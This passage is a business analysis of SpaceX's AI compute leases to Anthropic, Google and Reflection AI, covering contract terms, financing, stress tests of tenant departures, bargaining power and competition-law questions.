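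Anthropic could afford to pay extra to get chips sooner. Kahn puts the cost of serving its customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, when revenue was $16.28 billion, almost seven times as much. Even at double the usual price, a chip would have been worth renting if Anthropic would otherwise have turned paying customers away. This ratio somewhat overstates the return on an additional chip, since Anthropic also spends heavily on training the models that attract those customers.

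SpaceX's chips were also easier for Anthropic to use than they had been for xAI. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic has spent years building software that assigns work to different kinds of chips at different suppliers. Colossus 1's mix of processors is less of a problem for Anthropic, which already divides its work among chips designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD.

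The right to end the lease on 90 days' notice has some value to Anthropic too. Its own customers can mostly cut their use or leave with little or no notice, while its contracts with the big cloud companies require minimum payments into the 2030s. If demand had collapsed after the spring, Anthropic could have given up the SpaceX machines but would still have owed the cloud companies.

### Anthropic's other suppliers

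By early November, Anthropic had signed about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The table lists its main cloud suppliers. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the amounts for the three largest cloud companies, and *Anthropic Signs $35 Billion Cloud Deal With Nvidia-Backed Lambda* (Slashdot, 2026) gives the size of Lambda's site.

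| Supplier | Amount | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 to some time in 2029; full capacity due in December 2026 |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 |
| Nscale | up to $44.6 billion | six years; about 460 megawatts by the end of 2027 |
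| Lambda | $34.9 billion | about 350 megawatts in Texas; delivery uncertain |

Anthropic must pay the "at least" amounts in full, but it can avoid most of the maximum payable to SpaceX by ending the lease early. It has also ordered Google-designed chips for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. A filing on 10 November showed about $10 billion of new commitments by Anthropic to buy computing power from Microsoft and Google, according to 金融界's *Anthropic新增约100亿美元算力采购承诺 Lambda协议存取消风险* (2026) ("Anthropic adds about $10 billion of computing commitments; Lambda deal at risk of cancellation").

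The table omits Fluidstack, which builds and runs data centres for AI developers, because its arrangement is harder to compare. Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity* lists, among Anthropic's earlier deals, a plan to spend $50 billion on infrastructure through Fluidstack. Some of that spending may overlap with Anthropic's later leases for dedicated data centres.

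The smaller suppliers are less dependable. Nscale still has to find financing for its project. Lambda has missed a deadline, which gives Anthropic the right to cancel, though Anthropic says it does not currently intend to. 金融界 says Lambda failed to finish the data centre on time, but Patience calls it a missed lease deadline. Patience's version is more plausible, because news of the deal had come out only ten weeks earlier, which is too little time to build a 350-megawatt site.

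Anthropic's commitments to SpaceX come to at most $120.5 billion, or 13.5% of its $895.4 billion total. The part Anthropic must pay even if it leaves as early as possible is only about 2% of that total. Both figures understate SpaceX's current importance, because many of the other contracts run into the 2030s and some have yet to begin.

Current spending is a better guide. Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. If Anthropic is Customer B, 51% of that went to SpaceX.

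The share could rise further. At the full fee, Anthropic will owe SpaceX $9.3 billion a quarter, almost as much as it spent on all its computing in the third quarter. That is about $37 billion a year, more than the roughly $34 billion a year that Sean calculates for Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined. Anthropic expects $69.8 billion of its commitments to come due in the year to September 2027. If it keeps the SpaceX leases throughout that year, they will account for two-fifths to a half of its payments, depending on whether the $69.8 billion includes rent it could still avoid by ending the leases.

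### Suppliers that compete with Anthropic

Renting from a rival is normal for Anthropic. Google and Microsoft sell AI products that compete with Claude, and Amazon develops models of its own. In its prospectus, Anthropic calls its relationships with the three companies "multifaceted and complex". Forlini quotes Anthropic's warning that the companies could "prioritize their own compute needs" and might learn things about its business that "could inform their competitive strategies".

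The same risks apply to SpaceX, which needs chips for Grok and sells programming tools through Cursor. But the three cloud companies own shares in Anthropic, so they have a reason to want it to do well. Fortune (2026) put Google's stake at roughly 14% in June, worth about $135 billion at Anthropic's valuation then. If Google held back chips from Anthropic to help Gemini, it would damage one of its most valuable investments.

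Google has also agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, and Amazon up to $15 billion more, if Anthropic meets certain conditions, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). This ties Anthropic more closely to both companies. Amazon's money, for example, becomes available as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under their commercial agreements.

Suppliers that don't compete with Anthropic carry a different risk. Anthropic warns in its amended prospectus that some providers rely on outside financing to buy chips, and that if they lose that financing, capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that $213.8 billion of the commitments either depended on conditions such as financing and permits or could be terminated. Anthropic expected only $4.3 billion of that to fall due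 by September 2027. In 2026 Anthropic was largely choosing between rivals that already had machines and independent companies that still had to build them.

Anthropic's longer-term plan is a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners will find the land, power and buildings and run the data centres, and Anthropic will lease the chips inside. Anthropic has agreed to leases totalling $125.2 billion in rent over five years. The programme should make it less dependent on the big cloud companies, and it plans to use the new sites to replace expensive short-term capacity as they open.

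### Google's need for Nvidia chips

Google is a more surprising customer because it designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and rents computing power to other companies, including Anthropic. According to Popa, when Google signed the SpaceX lease in June, it described the machines as short-term "bridge" capacity to meet demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI agent platform for businesses.

Three years is long for a bridge arrangement, but the early exit makes the description reasonable and suggests that Google expected its own new data centres to take over eventually. Musk's claim in November that Google wanted to rent more suggests that demand still exceeded those data centres' capacity.

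Google has explained why it needed more capacity, but not why it chose Nvidia chips. The simplest explanation is that Google chose SpaceX because it had computing capacity ready to rent, and that capacity ran on Nvidia chips. Google could not have got a comparable number of extra TPUs by June, because someone had to manufacture them and build data centres for them.

Some of Google's cloud customers may also want Nvidia chips, because much AI software is written for those chips and moving it to TPUs takes work. Google could put those customers on the SpaceX machines and keep its own data centres for Gemini. This is an inference from how the two kinds of chip are used, and Google has not given it as a reason.

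Google's sales to Anthropic, another competitor, may also have contributed to the shortage that led it to rent from SpaceX. Anthropic signed its hosting agreement with Google in March, three months before Google turned to SpaceX. Anthropic's minimum payments average about $16.5 billion a year, compared with the roughly $11 billion a year that Google pays SpaceX. The dates fit this explanation, but Google has mentioned only Gemini Enterprise as a reason, and much of the capacity it sold Anthropic is for later years.

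Microsoft, like Google, rents computing power from other companies. Sean notes that Microsoft told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents was arriving later than planned. Even a company with many data centres can run short when demand grows faster than it can build.

### The pollution dispute in Memphis

Leasing Colossus 1 also linked Anthropic to an environmental controversy. xAI had installed gas turbines there to generate electricity before the grid could supply enough. In June 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, acting for the civil-rights organisation NAACP, announced plans to sue xAI for running turbines without the required air-pollution permits. xAI said that its temporary turbines complied with the law. In July the county health department granted xAI a permit for 15 turbines, but this did not settle whether the company had broken the law before then.

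All of this was public almost a year before Anthropic signed its lease. Runtime criticised xAI's "casual regard for environmental rules" and argued that Anthropic, as the first big customer, should press SpaceX to reduce air and water pollution around Memphis. It was unclear how much control Anthropic would have over the site.

SpaceX runs the buildings and their power supply, so Anthropic can ask for cleaner electricity but can't switch to it on its own. Anthropic has a fairly strong bargaining position because it pays more than any other tenant and has the right to leave. But a threat to leave over pollution would be hard to believe while Anthropic is short of chips.

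## What would happen to SpaceX if Anthropic or Google left?

If Anthropic ended its leases in the spring of 2027, SpaceX would lose about two-fifths of its revenue, and its costs would hardly fall. It could probably still pay its debts, because Starlink makes money and AI chips currently rent for several times what they cost to finance. But it would have to build much more slowly than Musk has promised. Losing Google would cost SpaceX less than a third as much.

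### A simple stress test

The figures here are illustrations based on the assumption that Anthropic is paying its full fee of $3.1 billion a month and Google $920 million, and that the rest of SpaceX stays at its third-quarter size.

On those assumptions, SpaceX takes in $21.6 billion a quarter, including $9.3 billion (43%) from Anthropic and $2.76 billion (13%) from Google. Anthropic would leave in two stages, in early April and at the end of May at the earliest, so SpaceX would lose between $3.1 billion and $9.3 billion from April to June. From July it would lose the full $9.3 billion every quarter.

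That would leave quarterly revenue of $12.3 billion, 16% less than in the third quarter of 2026. The fall looks modest because Anthropic was paying much less last summer. But SpaceX will already have bought and installed the extra machines, and it will still have to pay for them.

Most of the costs would remain. At the earlier estimate of $150 a month for each chip's electricity, switching off the 545,000 to 805,000 GPUs that Anthropic may have by the end of 2026 would save about $250 million to $360 million a quarter. If SpaceX also cut half of its other running costs for those machines, it would save a total of $500 million to $800 million a quarter. Even then, profit would fall by $8.5 billion to $8.8 billion a quarter, more than three and a half times what Starlink's segment earned in the third quarter.

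The accounts also suggest that most of the AI segment's costs are fixed. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the segment's adjusted EBITDA was $1.15 billion in the second quarter, which is $2.41 billion more than its operating result. That difference made up 63% of the segment's costs and is mostly depreciation, which SpaceX must record with or without tenants.

The effect on SpaceX would depend mainly on how soon it found new tenants and what they paid. The table shows the rent SpaceX would lose in the year after a customer left.

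| What happens to the machines | Anthropic leaves | Google leaves | Both leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rents them for a year | $37.2 billion | $11.0 billion | $48.2 billion |
| New tenants after three months, same price | $9.3 billion | $2.8 billion | $12.1 billion |
| New tenants after three months, 30% less | $17.7 billion | $5.2 billion | $22.9 billion |
| No gap, but 30% less | $11.2 billion | $3.3 billion | $14.5 billion |

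A price cut can cost SpaceX more than a short gap between customers. If Anthropic stayed at a 30% discount, SpaceX would lose $11.2 billion in a year, more than if Anthropic left and another customer took the machines three months later at the old price. The losses from the discount would also continue after that year.

A 30% cut is plausible. The H100, now four years old, rents for 27% as much as a B300. If rental prices fall by the same percentage each year, that is a drop of about 28% a year, so a new tenant in the summer of 2027 could expect a discount of nearly 30% just because the chips would be a year older.

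Finding tenants within three months would be harder. Including the 90 days of notice, SpaceX would have six months to look. But Anthropic's share of the machines is five to seven times as large as Google's lease, and 30 to 45 times as large as Reflection AI's.

### Can SpaceX pay for what it is building?

SpaceX's largest new obligation is a lease for GPU equipment. On 1 December it agreed to rent up to $51.3 billion of the equipment from a company managed by an affiliate of Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, according to Faisal (2026) in *SpaceX Signs $51.3 Billion GPU Lease With Apollo*. The machines will use Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, and the first should arrive in the first half of 2027.

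This is the same financing that earlier coverage put at $40 billion, so adding the reported figures together would count the same chips more than once. Musk announced the $40 billion figure on 25 October, according to Reuters' *Musk says SpaceX raised $40 billion in debt for GPUs* (2026). Reuters' *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing* (2026) reported that the lenders had raised it to about $44 billion by 20 November. The newest figure, which EconoTimes' *SpaceX Secures Up to $51.3 Billion GPU Financing Deal* (2026) also gives, is higher mainly because it includes about $7.7 billion that SpaceX will pay up front.

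SpaceX will pay off each batch of equipment over about five years, at an average interest rate of 8.28%. Faisal estimates that SpaceX will owe roughly $12.5 billion in rent on the equipment in the first full year after all of it has arrived. Google's rent to SpaceX, $11.0 billion a year, would not cover that. To end the lease on a batch early, SpaceX would have to pay the outstanding balance and compensate the lender.

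Musk described the debt in October as "primarily callable", meaning the borrower can repay it early. That option helps a company that finds a cheaper loan much more than one that has just lost its biggest customer and needs to keep its cash.

Still, SpaceX can easily afford these payments while chips are scarce. In the first full year, the monthly payments are about 2% of the equipment's price. Google's monthly payments to SpaceX are about 10% of the estimated price of the chips it rents. At Google's rate, SpaceX could pay Apollo by renting out only a quarter of the new machines, although it would also have to pay for buildings and electricity.

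Losing Anthropic would therefore threaten SpaceX's expansion much more than its survival. SpaceX told investors to expect 2.5 to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of the year. Musk wants to add 10 gigawatts in 2027, for a total of about 13, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic要跑？* (2026) ("Is Anthropic about to leave?"). SpaceX has been spending $31 million to $41 million per megawatt, so 10 gigawatts would cost $310 billion to $410 billion, or eight to eleven years of Anthropic's full rent.

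The target probably includes sites that will not have all their chips by then. *SpaceX postQ* (Patra and Kapadia, 2026) describes an August version of the target, 15 to 20 gigawatts by the end of 2027, as "AI power and cooling capacity". The investment bank Nomura estimates that SpaceX may need up to 30,000 Vera Rubin racks next year. At 72 chips per rack, that is about 2.2 million GPUs, which would use about 4.3 gigawatts if they drew as much power as today's chips. Newer chips probably need more, but 30,000 racks is still hard to reconcile with 10 gigawatts of working machines.

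Other plans are more definite. SpaceX said in November that it would invest $74 billion in data centres in Arizona and Texas, an amount equal to two years of Anthropic's rent. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX closes $40 billion debt financing for GPUs* puts additional capital spending in the fourth quarter alone at up to $40 billion. In February, SpaceX had already leased $5.4 billion of GPUs for five years from a fund run by Valor Equity Partners, according to State Street's *VCI Asset Holdings 2*.

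Even in June, before most of these announcements, the rating agency S&P expected SpaceX to spend more cash than it brought in until 2030. It forecast that borrowings would reach $132 billion in 2028, up from almost nothing after subtracting cash, Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported. Anthropic's lease has more than doubled in value since then, and the extra rent may have improved the outlook, but SpaceX's building plans have also grown.

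SpaceX can count on only a small part of the rent, according to its own accounts. The cloud agreements it signed in the second quarter had headline values totaling about $80 billion, but it reported only $14.1 billion in contracted sales from them. That is close to the roughly $13 billion that Anthropic and Google would have had to pay even if they had cancelled then, so SpaceX seems to have left out most of the rent that customers could cancel.

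If a customer left, SpaceX could order fewer chips and postpone new buildings. It also had about $100 billion in cash and securities in August. This makes it much safer than a company that has already spent everything it could borrow, as long as it does not spend the cash before the customer gives notice.

### Does Anthropic want to leave?

On 11 November, several posts on X claimed to describe a meeting between Anthropic and stock analysts. According to the posts, Anthropic would not continue its SpaceX leases beyond mid-2027. Anthropic has not confirmed this. 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026) ("Musk responds to reports that Anthropic may not renew") reported Musk's reply that SpaceX would be happy to take the computing power back but that he expected the opposite to happen.

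A week later, at the DealBook conference, Musk said Anthropic had told him it would very probably keep renting and wanted to rent much more (金融界's *特斯拉CEO埃隆·马斯克：Anthropic表示，他们极有可能继续从SpaceX(SPCX.O)租用算力* (2026)). He said Anthropic would want another 10 gigawatts in the case it considered most likely. Seyfferth's *Musk* (2026), a German article about the same remarks, gives the same figure.

The 10-gigawatt figure warrants caution. By the end of the year, Anthropic's machines at SpaceX will use roughly 1.1 to 1.6 gigawatts, and it will pay $37 billion a year for them. At that price, another 10 gigawatts would cost $230 billion to $340 billion a year. In November, all of Anthropic's computing commitments totaled about $895 billion, including some that run into the 2030s. Anthropic may well have talked about 10 gigawatts, but it must have meant many years from now or at a much lower price.

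Anthropic enlarged the lease when it could have left, which is better evidence that it will stay for now. But it plans to replace expensive short-term capacity as its own sites open, and Amazon alone may supply up to 5 gigawatts. Anthropic will probably keep most of the SpaceX machines beyond the spring of 2027, but it is unlikely to keep them all until 2029 at today's price.

Google's position is similar. Musk's claim that Google wants to rent more has some independent support. In late October, the finance chief of Alphabet, Google's parent company, told analysts that Google's cloud business had begun using other companies' computing power at the end of the third quarter and would use more in the fourth. But Google regards this capacity as temporary, and the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) notes that Google expects to spend $195 billion to $205 billion on capital investment this year, much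 of it on its own infrastructure.

### Is the short notice period good for SpaceX?

Sridhar Tayur, a professor of operations management at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune in July that the 90-day clause could both help and hurt SpaceX, because the company can reclaim chips for Grok but its customers can leave for something cheaper.

Musk thinks SpaceX will gain more from the clause than it loses. In October he said he would rather rent at close to the spot price, the price for immediate use, than fix a price for years, because he expected computing power to become more valuable. If market rents rose by 30% and Anthropic agreed to pay the difference, SpaceX would collect another $11.2 billion a year. The clause would cost SpaceX the same amount if rents fell by 30%.

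The gains and losses are equal in size but would affect SpaceX differently. Extra rent would add to profits that SpaceX could spend as it liked, whereas a shortfall would come while it owed five years of fixed payments for chips. A company with fixed payments would normally want at least some of its customers on fixed rents. SpaceX has instead bet on rising prices with borrowed money, and so far the bet has succeeded.

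Musk wrote on 28 November that rents were falling for clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs but still rising, sometimes a lot, for large clusters with fast connections. He added that SpaceX's average rent per GPU was going up. Hourly prices for single chips moved in both directions that week, but they are a poor guide to rents for large clusters, so they don't show whether he was right.

If Musk is right about large clusters, Colossus 2 should be fairly easy to rent out again. Colossus 1 would be harder because its chips are mismatched and its connections are slow. A new tenant might want it only for running trained models, which smaller and cheaper clusters can also do.

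### Who else could rent the machines?

SpaceX needs more customers even if Anthropic and Google both stay. 凤凰网 reports that Musk said in October he expected to use about half of SpaceX's computing power internally, give or take ten percentage points, and rent out the rest. If SpaceX has 13 gigawatts at the end of 2027, the rented half would be 6.5 gigawatts. It will be renting out between 1.3 and 1.9 gigawatts by the end of this year, so it has to find tenants for about four times as much.

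Very few companies can rent hundreds of thousands of GPUs at once, and most of them are building their own data centres. Microsoft and the Pentagon are possible tenants, but Meta could become a competitor, since it has discussed renting out its own computing power.

OpenAI is one of the few other companies with large enough computing needs, but Musk said on 18 November that SpaceX's outlook assumed no future sales to it. He also linked any problems with OpenAI's products to whether its computing needs would grow quickly enough, according to EconoTimes. Sam Altman has said that chipmakers expected OpenAI to use more chips than OpenAI itself expected. The assumption of no sales is sensible in a forecast because SpaceX could then meet its projections even if OpenAI bought nothing. But refusing to deal with OpenAI would be a handicap if SpaceX suddenly had half a million idle GPUs.

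SpaceX could also use the machines itself. Taking back everything Anthropic rents would give it 70% to 160% more chips than it is likely to keep for its own use at the end of 2026. That might help Grok a great deal, but Grok earns far less per chip than Anthropic pays, so SpaceX would lose most of the income. Musk's remark that he would be happy to have the chips back is believable as a wish for a better Grok, but taking them back does not yet make much financial sense.

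If SpaceX merges with Tesla, Tesla could become another user of the computing power inside the company. News reports on 29 November said that the two were close to agreeing a merger and could settle the terms by the end of the year. Tesla planned to have 400 megawatts of computing power by the end of 2026 to train software for self-driving cars and humanoid robots. That is only 4% of the 10 gigawatts Musk wants to add next year, so Tesla's demand would replace little of Anthropic's unless it grew very quickly.

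### What does Musk say about other neoclouds?

Musk has been warning that renting out chips is a dangerous business for other companies. On 24 October he said that some capacity in partly built data centres might go unused. The next day he broadly agreed with the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who expected more idle computing power in 2027 than the market did. Musk wrote that lenders had almost stopped lending to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres, as *SpaceX secures $40B in financing for GPUs* (Sinkewicz, 2026) also reported. He predicted that more than 200 neoclouds would die or merge.

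The research firm Gartner is also pessimistic, and expects most neoclouds to lose their independence by 2030. SpaceX is far too large to be bought, but if so many of these companies have to sell themselves, renting out chips will probably have become much less profitable for SpaceX too.

Musk argues that SpaceX should be treated differently because it has Starlink, a rocket business and an investment-grade credit rating. This is a good argument that SpaceX would survive, because Starlink and the rocket business would keep earning money even if every AI customer left. The argument gets weaker as the leases grow and those businesses supply a smaller share of revenue.

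A collapse among the neoclouds could help or hurt SpaceX. SpaceX would have fewer competitors, and reluctant lenders would stop some new data centres from opening. But whoever bought a bankrupt company's chips cheaply could rent them out cheaply and still make a profit, which would push down the price SpaceX could charge.

### How have investors and lenders reacted?

Shareholders have worried more about SpaceX's spending than about its customers. The shares fell after the first quarterly results in August, by 11% according to The Next Web and 14% according to Patra and Kapadia, who blame heavy spending on AI. The share price recovered within days, even though early shareholders became free to sell another 911.5 million shares.

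At the same time, analysts raised their average forecast for SpaceX's 2026 revenue by 14.3%, to $45.9 billion, and changed their forecast for the year from a $1.5 billion loss to a $3.1 billion profit. They also raised their forecasts of AI capital spending by 39.3%. SpaceX could earn more in 2026 and still face a big risk in 2027, because the leases produce profits immediately and the bill for the new machines comes later.

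The news on 29 October that Anthropic was Customer B had little effect on SpaceX's shares, which closed 0.92% lower that day and lost another 1.7% after hours (杨, 2026, *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元*). Most investors had probably guessed who the customer was, and SpaceX had disclosed the exit clause in May. Ehsan suggests the market may come to value the AI business like a cloud landlord rather than a model developer.

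Lenders have reacted more strongly. SpaceX paid an average of about 5.86% on the bonds it sold in June. *SpaceX $40 billion debt deal gets pricey as AI fears spread* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) reports that by 22 October, lenders wanted about 7.75% for the safer part of the GPU financing and 8.3% for the riskiest part. The final lease has an average rate of 8.28%, which adds about $1 billion to SpaceX's interest costs in the first full year compared with June's rate.

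It is hard to tell how much of the increase reflects the risk of losing Anthropic. DiMauro and Hoffman attribute it to nervousness about AI in general, and the GPU financing differs from ordinary company bonds. Demand was strong enough for the lenders to enlarge the deal, with early commitments from BlackRock, Goldman Sachs' asset management arm and clients of the investment firm KKR. Lenders seem to think the risk has gone up but that 8% compensates them for it.

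Cape Fear Advisors argued in October that a good credit rating on such debt had to be based on the borrower's own strength, the contracts the chips would serve, or the chip supplier's credit. Contracts that customers can end in 90 days provide weak support for five years of payments. Lenders are therefore relying mostly on SpaceX, which reportedly owes the rent whatever the equipment's condition.

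If SpaceX could not pay, lenders would have to recover their money from the chips. KBRA (2026), a rating agency, wrote in June that the main question in such deals was whether customers would still want the chips at an attractive price after the original contract ended, not just whether the chips still worked. Faisal reports that KBRA has also pointed to uncertainty about what SpaceX's GPUs would fetch in a forced sale. Such a sale would most likely follow a fall in rents, when buyers would pay the least for the chips.

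## Does renting out computing power give SpaceX power over its customers?

SpaceX has considerable power over Anthropic for now, probably more over Reflection AI, and little over Google. From early 2027 it can threaten to end Anthropic's leases, and Anthropic would struggle to replace so many chips quickly. The threat will weaken as other suppliers' data centres open, and carrying it out could cost SpaceX its largest customer's rent.

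In its June prospectus, SpaceX warns that its own suppliers also serve its competitors and could give those competitors priority, raise prices at short notice, demand large prepayments or deliver late. Anthropic and Google face much the same risks when they rent from SpaceX.

### What could SpaceX do to a tenant?

The most serious thing SpaceX could do is end a lease, which the published terms allow on 90 days' notice after the initial period. PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion in duplicate capacity, technical changes and slower service. Anthropic was then due to pay $1.25 billion a month in rent. If the cost of moving has risen in proportion to the rent, it is now about $7 billion to $12 billion.

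Anthropic could afford that. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its money on hand at $131 billion. Finding the chips would be harder. The chipmaker AMD has agreed to supply Anthropic with up to two gigawatts of capacity, the first due in the first half of 2027, and TeraWulf, a data-centre company, will add about 0.4 gigawatts from late 2027, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Anthropic's machines at SpaceX will use roughly 1.1 to 1.6 gigawatts, so AMD's first gigawatt could replace most of them if it arrives on time, but Anthropic presumably ordered that capacity for growth. Losing SpaceX in the spring would therefore probably tighten usage limits and delay Anthropic's expansion, but would be unlikely to shut Claude down.

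PitchBook raised its score for Anthropic's "compute independence" from 5 to 8 after the SpaceX lease became public, although it noted that SpaceX was a direct competitor. It reasoned that a contracted price is easier to analyse than a changing market price. A better reason for the higher score is that, without the lease, Anthropic would have relied even more on Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

Reflection AI is in a weaker position. Axios reports that its lease has the same 90-day clause after the first three months, and that the machines add to its capacity for training models. A developer can save a half-trained model and continue elsewhere, but only if it can find a similar cluster. Reflection pays less than 4% of the three tenants' combined rent, so SpaceX would lose little by ending the lease. Google is in the strongest position because it has its own chips and data centres and rents from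 SpaceX only to cover a temporary shortage.

The contracts set a monthly fee, so SpaceX can't raise it on its own. Once it can give notice to end a contract, though, it can make the customer choose between paying more and leaving. Anthropic would be the obvious customer to start with, because it pays less than half as much per GPU for its first 325,000 GPUs as Google pays for its own, although many of Anthropic's are older.

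Anthropic's cost of moving gives a rough idea of how much SpaceX could charge above the market price. PitchBook's estimate of that cost equals 2.4 to 4 months' rent, or 8% to 13% of the rent over the 30 months from spring 2027 to autumn 2029. Anthropic might accept a premium of about that size to avoid moving, and might pay more if no comparable cluster were available. If rents fall, Anthropic can use the same clause to demand a discount.

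Refusing to sell is a weaker threat, at least against a large developer. Musk has left OpenAI out of SpaceX's sales forecasts, and OpenAI has still released some of the best models in the world. In 2024 it even took computing capacity originally intended for Musk, according to Axios. SpaceX could do more harm by refusing a start-up that few other suppliers would serve.

SpaceX could also favour one customer over another when new chips arrive. Alberto made this argument in May in *Elon Musk, Kingmaker*, using the game theory term for a player who cannot win but can decide who does. He thought Musk had given Anthropic an advantage in the AI race, partly out of hatred for Sam Altman.

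The lease helped Anthropic, but the company was already winning customers and could pay. Its annualised revenue had more than tripled in the months before the deal. A month later Musk also rented to Google, one of Anthropic's main competitors, which suggests he wasn't trying to pick a winner. If SpaceX does favour anyone in future, it will most likely be Grok. According to the prospectus, the Anthropic agreements allow SpaceX to move the capacity to its own projects.

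### What can a landlord see?

SpaceX runs the buildings, so it can presumably measure how much electricity each tenant's machines draw and how much data goes in and out. It might be able to guess from this when Anthropic is training a new model, because a large training run tends to keep thousands of chips busy day and night, while the load from a chatbot rises and falls with its users' working hours.

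Seeing the model itself would be much harder. The prospectus says that the customer keeps ownership of its content, AI models and related data. Ownership would give Anthropic grounds to sue if SpaceX copied something, but it does not physically stop anyone from looking. Encryption can, and Nvidia's recent chips can keep data encrypted while processing it. The published terms do not say whether Anthropic uses this feature at SpaceX, and there is no evidence that SpaceX has tried to inspect a customer's work.

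There is better evidence that SpaceX learns about its customers' plans, since they have to tell it how much capacity they want and when. When Musk said publicly in November that Anthropic and Google both wanted to rent more, he also gave other suppliers, and competitors of Anthropic and Google, some idea of how short of chips the two companies expected to be.

### Musk's condition on customers

When SpaceX and Anthropic announced their deal in May, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX would provide computing power to AI companies that were "taking the right steps to ensure it is good for humanity", as Willison quotes him. Musk added that SpaceX would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if a customer's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity".

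Musk claimed a right to take capacity back, but it is doubtful that the contract contains such a condition. The companies' announcement did not mention it, and Euronews (2026) noted that nobody had confirmed whether it was in the agreement. NDTV wrote that the contract "allegedly includes" a "Humanity Clause", but the only wording it gave came from Musk's post.

The summary of the contracts in SpaceX's prospectus covers the price, the length, the number of chips, the notice period and the customer's ownership of its models. Neither the summary nor the passages on cancellation that Cape Fear Advisors quotes from Anthropic's October filing contain a condition about humanity. SpaceX has not filed the contracts themselves, so such a clause could still exist. But a right to cut off its biggest AI customer at once would have been important to investors, so SpaceX would have had good reason to mention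 it.

Most likely, Musk was describing how he might use the ordinary right to give notice. He doesn't need a special clause for that, because the published terms don't require a reason. A humanity clause would give SpaceX more power only if it let the company act during the initial period or with less than 90 days' notice.

On 28 May, Musk said that SpaceX might need the chips itself, but promised that it "won't leave them hanging and will provide a reasonable off-ramp", according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Is Already Preparing to Evict Anthropic from SpaceX’s Data Center*. This promise is friendlier than the one about humanity, but as a post on X it may be no more binding.

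If Musk applied the condition, he would presumably decide himself what counts as harm, as Willison points out. He would also have conflicts of interest, since SpaceX sells programming tools that compete with Anthropic's and he has fought OpenAI's leaders in court. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether he had acted for safety, commercial or personal reasons.

Gene Munster, an investor, told Roytburg in May that the Anthropic deal had an 80% chance of still existing in two years. He attributed the remaining risk more to Musk, who "can change his mind", than to the clause. His worry was sensible after Musk's sudden turn from hostility to praise, but Anthropic has since enlarged the deal, so it evidently thinks the risk is worth taking.

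### Who needs the other more?

Anthropic will provide about two-fifths of SpaceX's revenue once it pays the full fee, and SpaceX probably received about half of Anthropic's computing spending last summer. Either company could hurt the other badly by ending the arrangement. Their relative bargaining power depends mainly on whether computing power is scarce.

On 1 June, SpaceX's lawyers assured the SEC that the company could easily find other tenants for Anthropic's capacity, while its amended prospectus warned that an industry downturn could leave it with "excess capacity that we cannot easily redeploy". These statements are compatible because they describe different market conditions. SpaceX's threat to end the lease is more believable in a shortage, when it could find a new tenant sooner than Anthropic could find new chips, whereas Anthropic's threat to leave is more believable in a downturn,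 when SpaceX could struggle to replace it.

The balance of power will probably shift towards Anthropic during 2027, even without a downturn. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* called the Colossus capacity a "near-term bridge" for Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors argue that a company uses the machines it owns or has already paid for before it pays rent on others, so Anthropic would give up SpaceX's machines first. This assumes that Anthropic's demand grows more slowly than its new supply, which it did not do in 2026.

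SpaceX's bargaining power over Anthropic should therefore be greatest in the spring and summer of 2027, after SpaceX gains the right to give notice and before most of the alternatives open. But SpaceX will also be paying for many new chips then and will badly need the income, so it seems much more likely to demand higher rent than to end the lease.

### Is there a competition problem?

American law generally lets a company choose its customers. Refusing to sell becomes a legal problem mainly when the seller has monopoly power or has agreed with others to refuse. SpaceX does not appear to have a monopoly in computing power, since Anthropic alone has large contracts with at least five other suppliers.

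The prospectus warns that SpaceX's leading position in some markets, particularly rocket launches, could attract more scrutiny under competition law. Its summary of the AI business presents renting to other developers as an advantage, because SpaceX can earn money from a chip either through its own products or through rent. It also says SpaceX has enough capacity for both its own models and the Anthropic agreements.

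SpaceX's access to its customers' plans is a more plausible concern than monopoly. Competition law limits what rivals may tell each other about their future plans, and a lease requires Anthropic to tell SpaceX how much it expects to grow. Companies usually handle this by keeping a customer's plans from staff who work on competing products. SpaceX may do so, but that would not keep the information from Musk, who oversees both the leases and Grok.

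The SEC's question about the Anthropic agreements concerned what SpaceX had to disclose to investors. Usvyatsky and McKenna (2026), in *Post-mortem*, count four rounds of comments in the SEC's review of the listing, which is a normal number. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, not the SEC, enforce the competition laws, and they can look into an arrangement without announcing it.

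Chatbot subscribers filed a competition lawsuit against SpaceX's AI unit, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 18 September, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development. The lawsuit is not about SpaceX's power over its computing customers. The leases fit poorly with the allegation, because SpaceX has been supplying Anthropic and Google with computing power that helps them develop AI faster.

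### Do the leases speed up AI?

They probably did in 2026, because SpaceX was using the chips badly and the developer that leased them had too few. Analysts disagreed at first about whether SpaceX had chips to spare.

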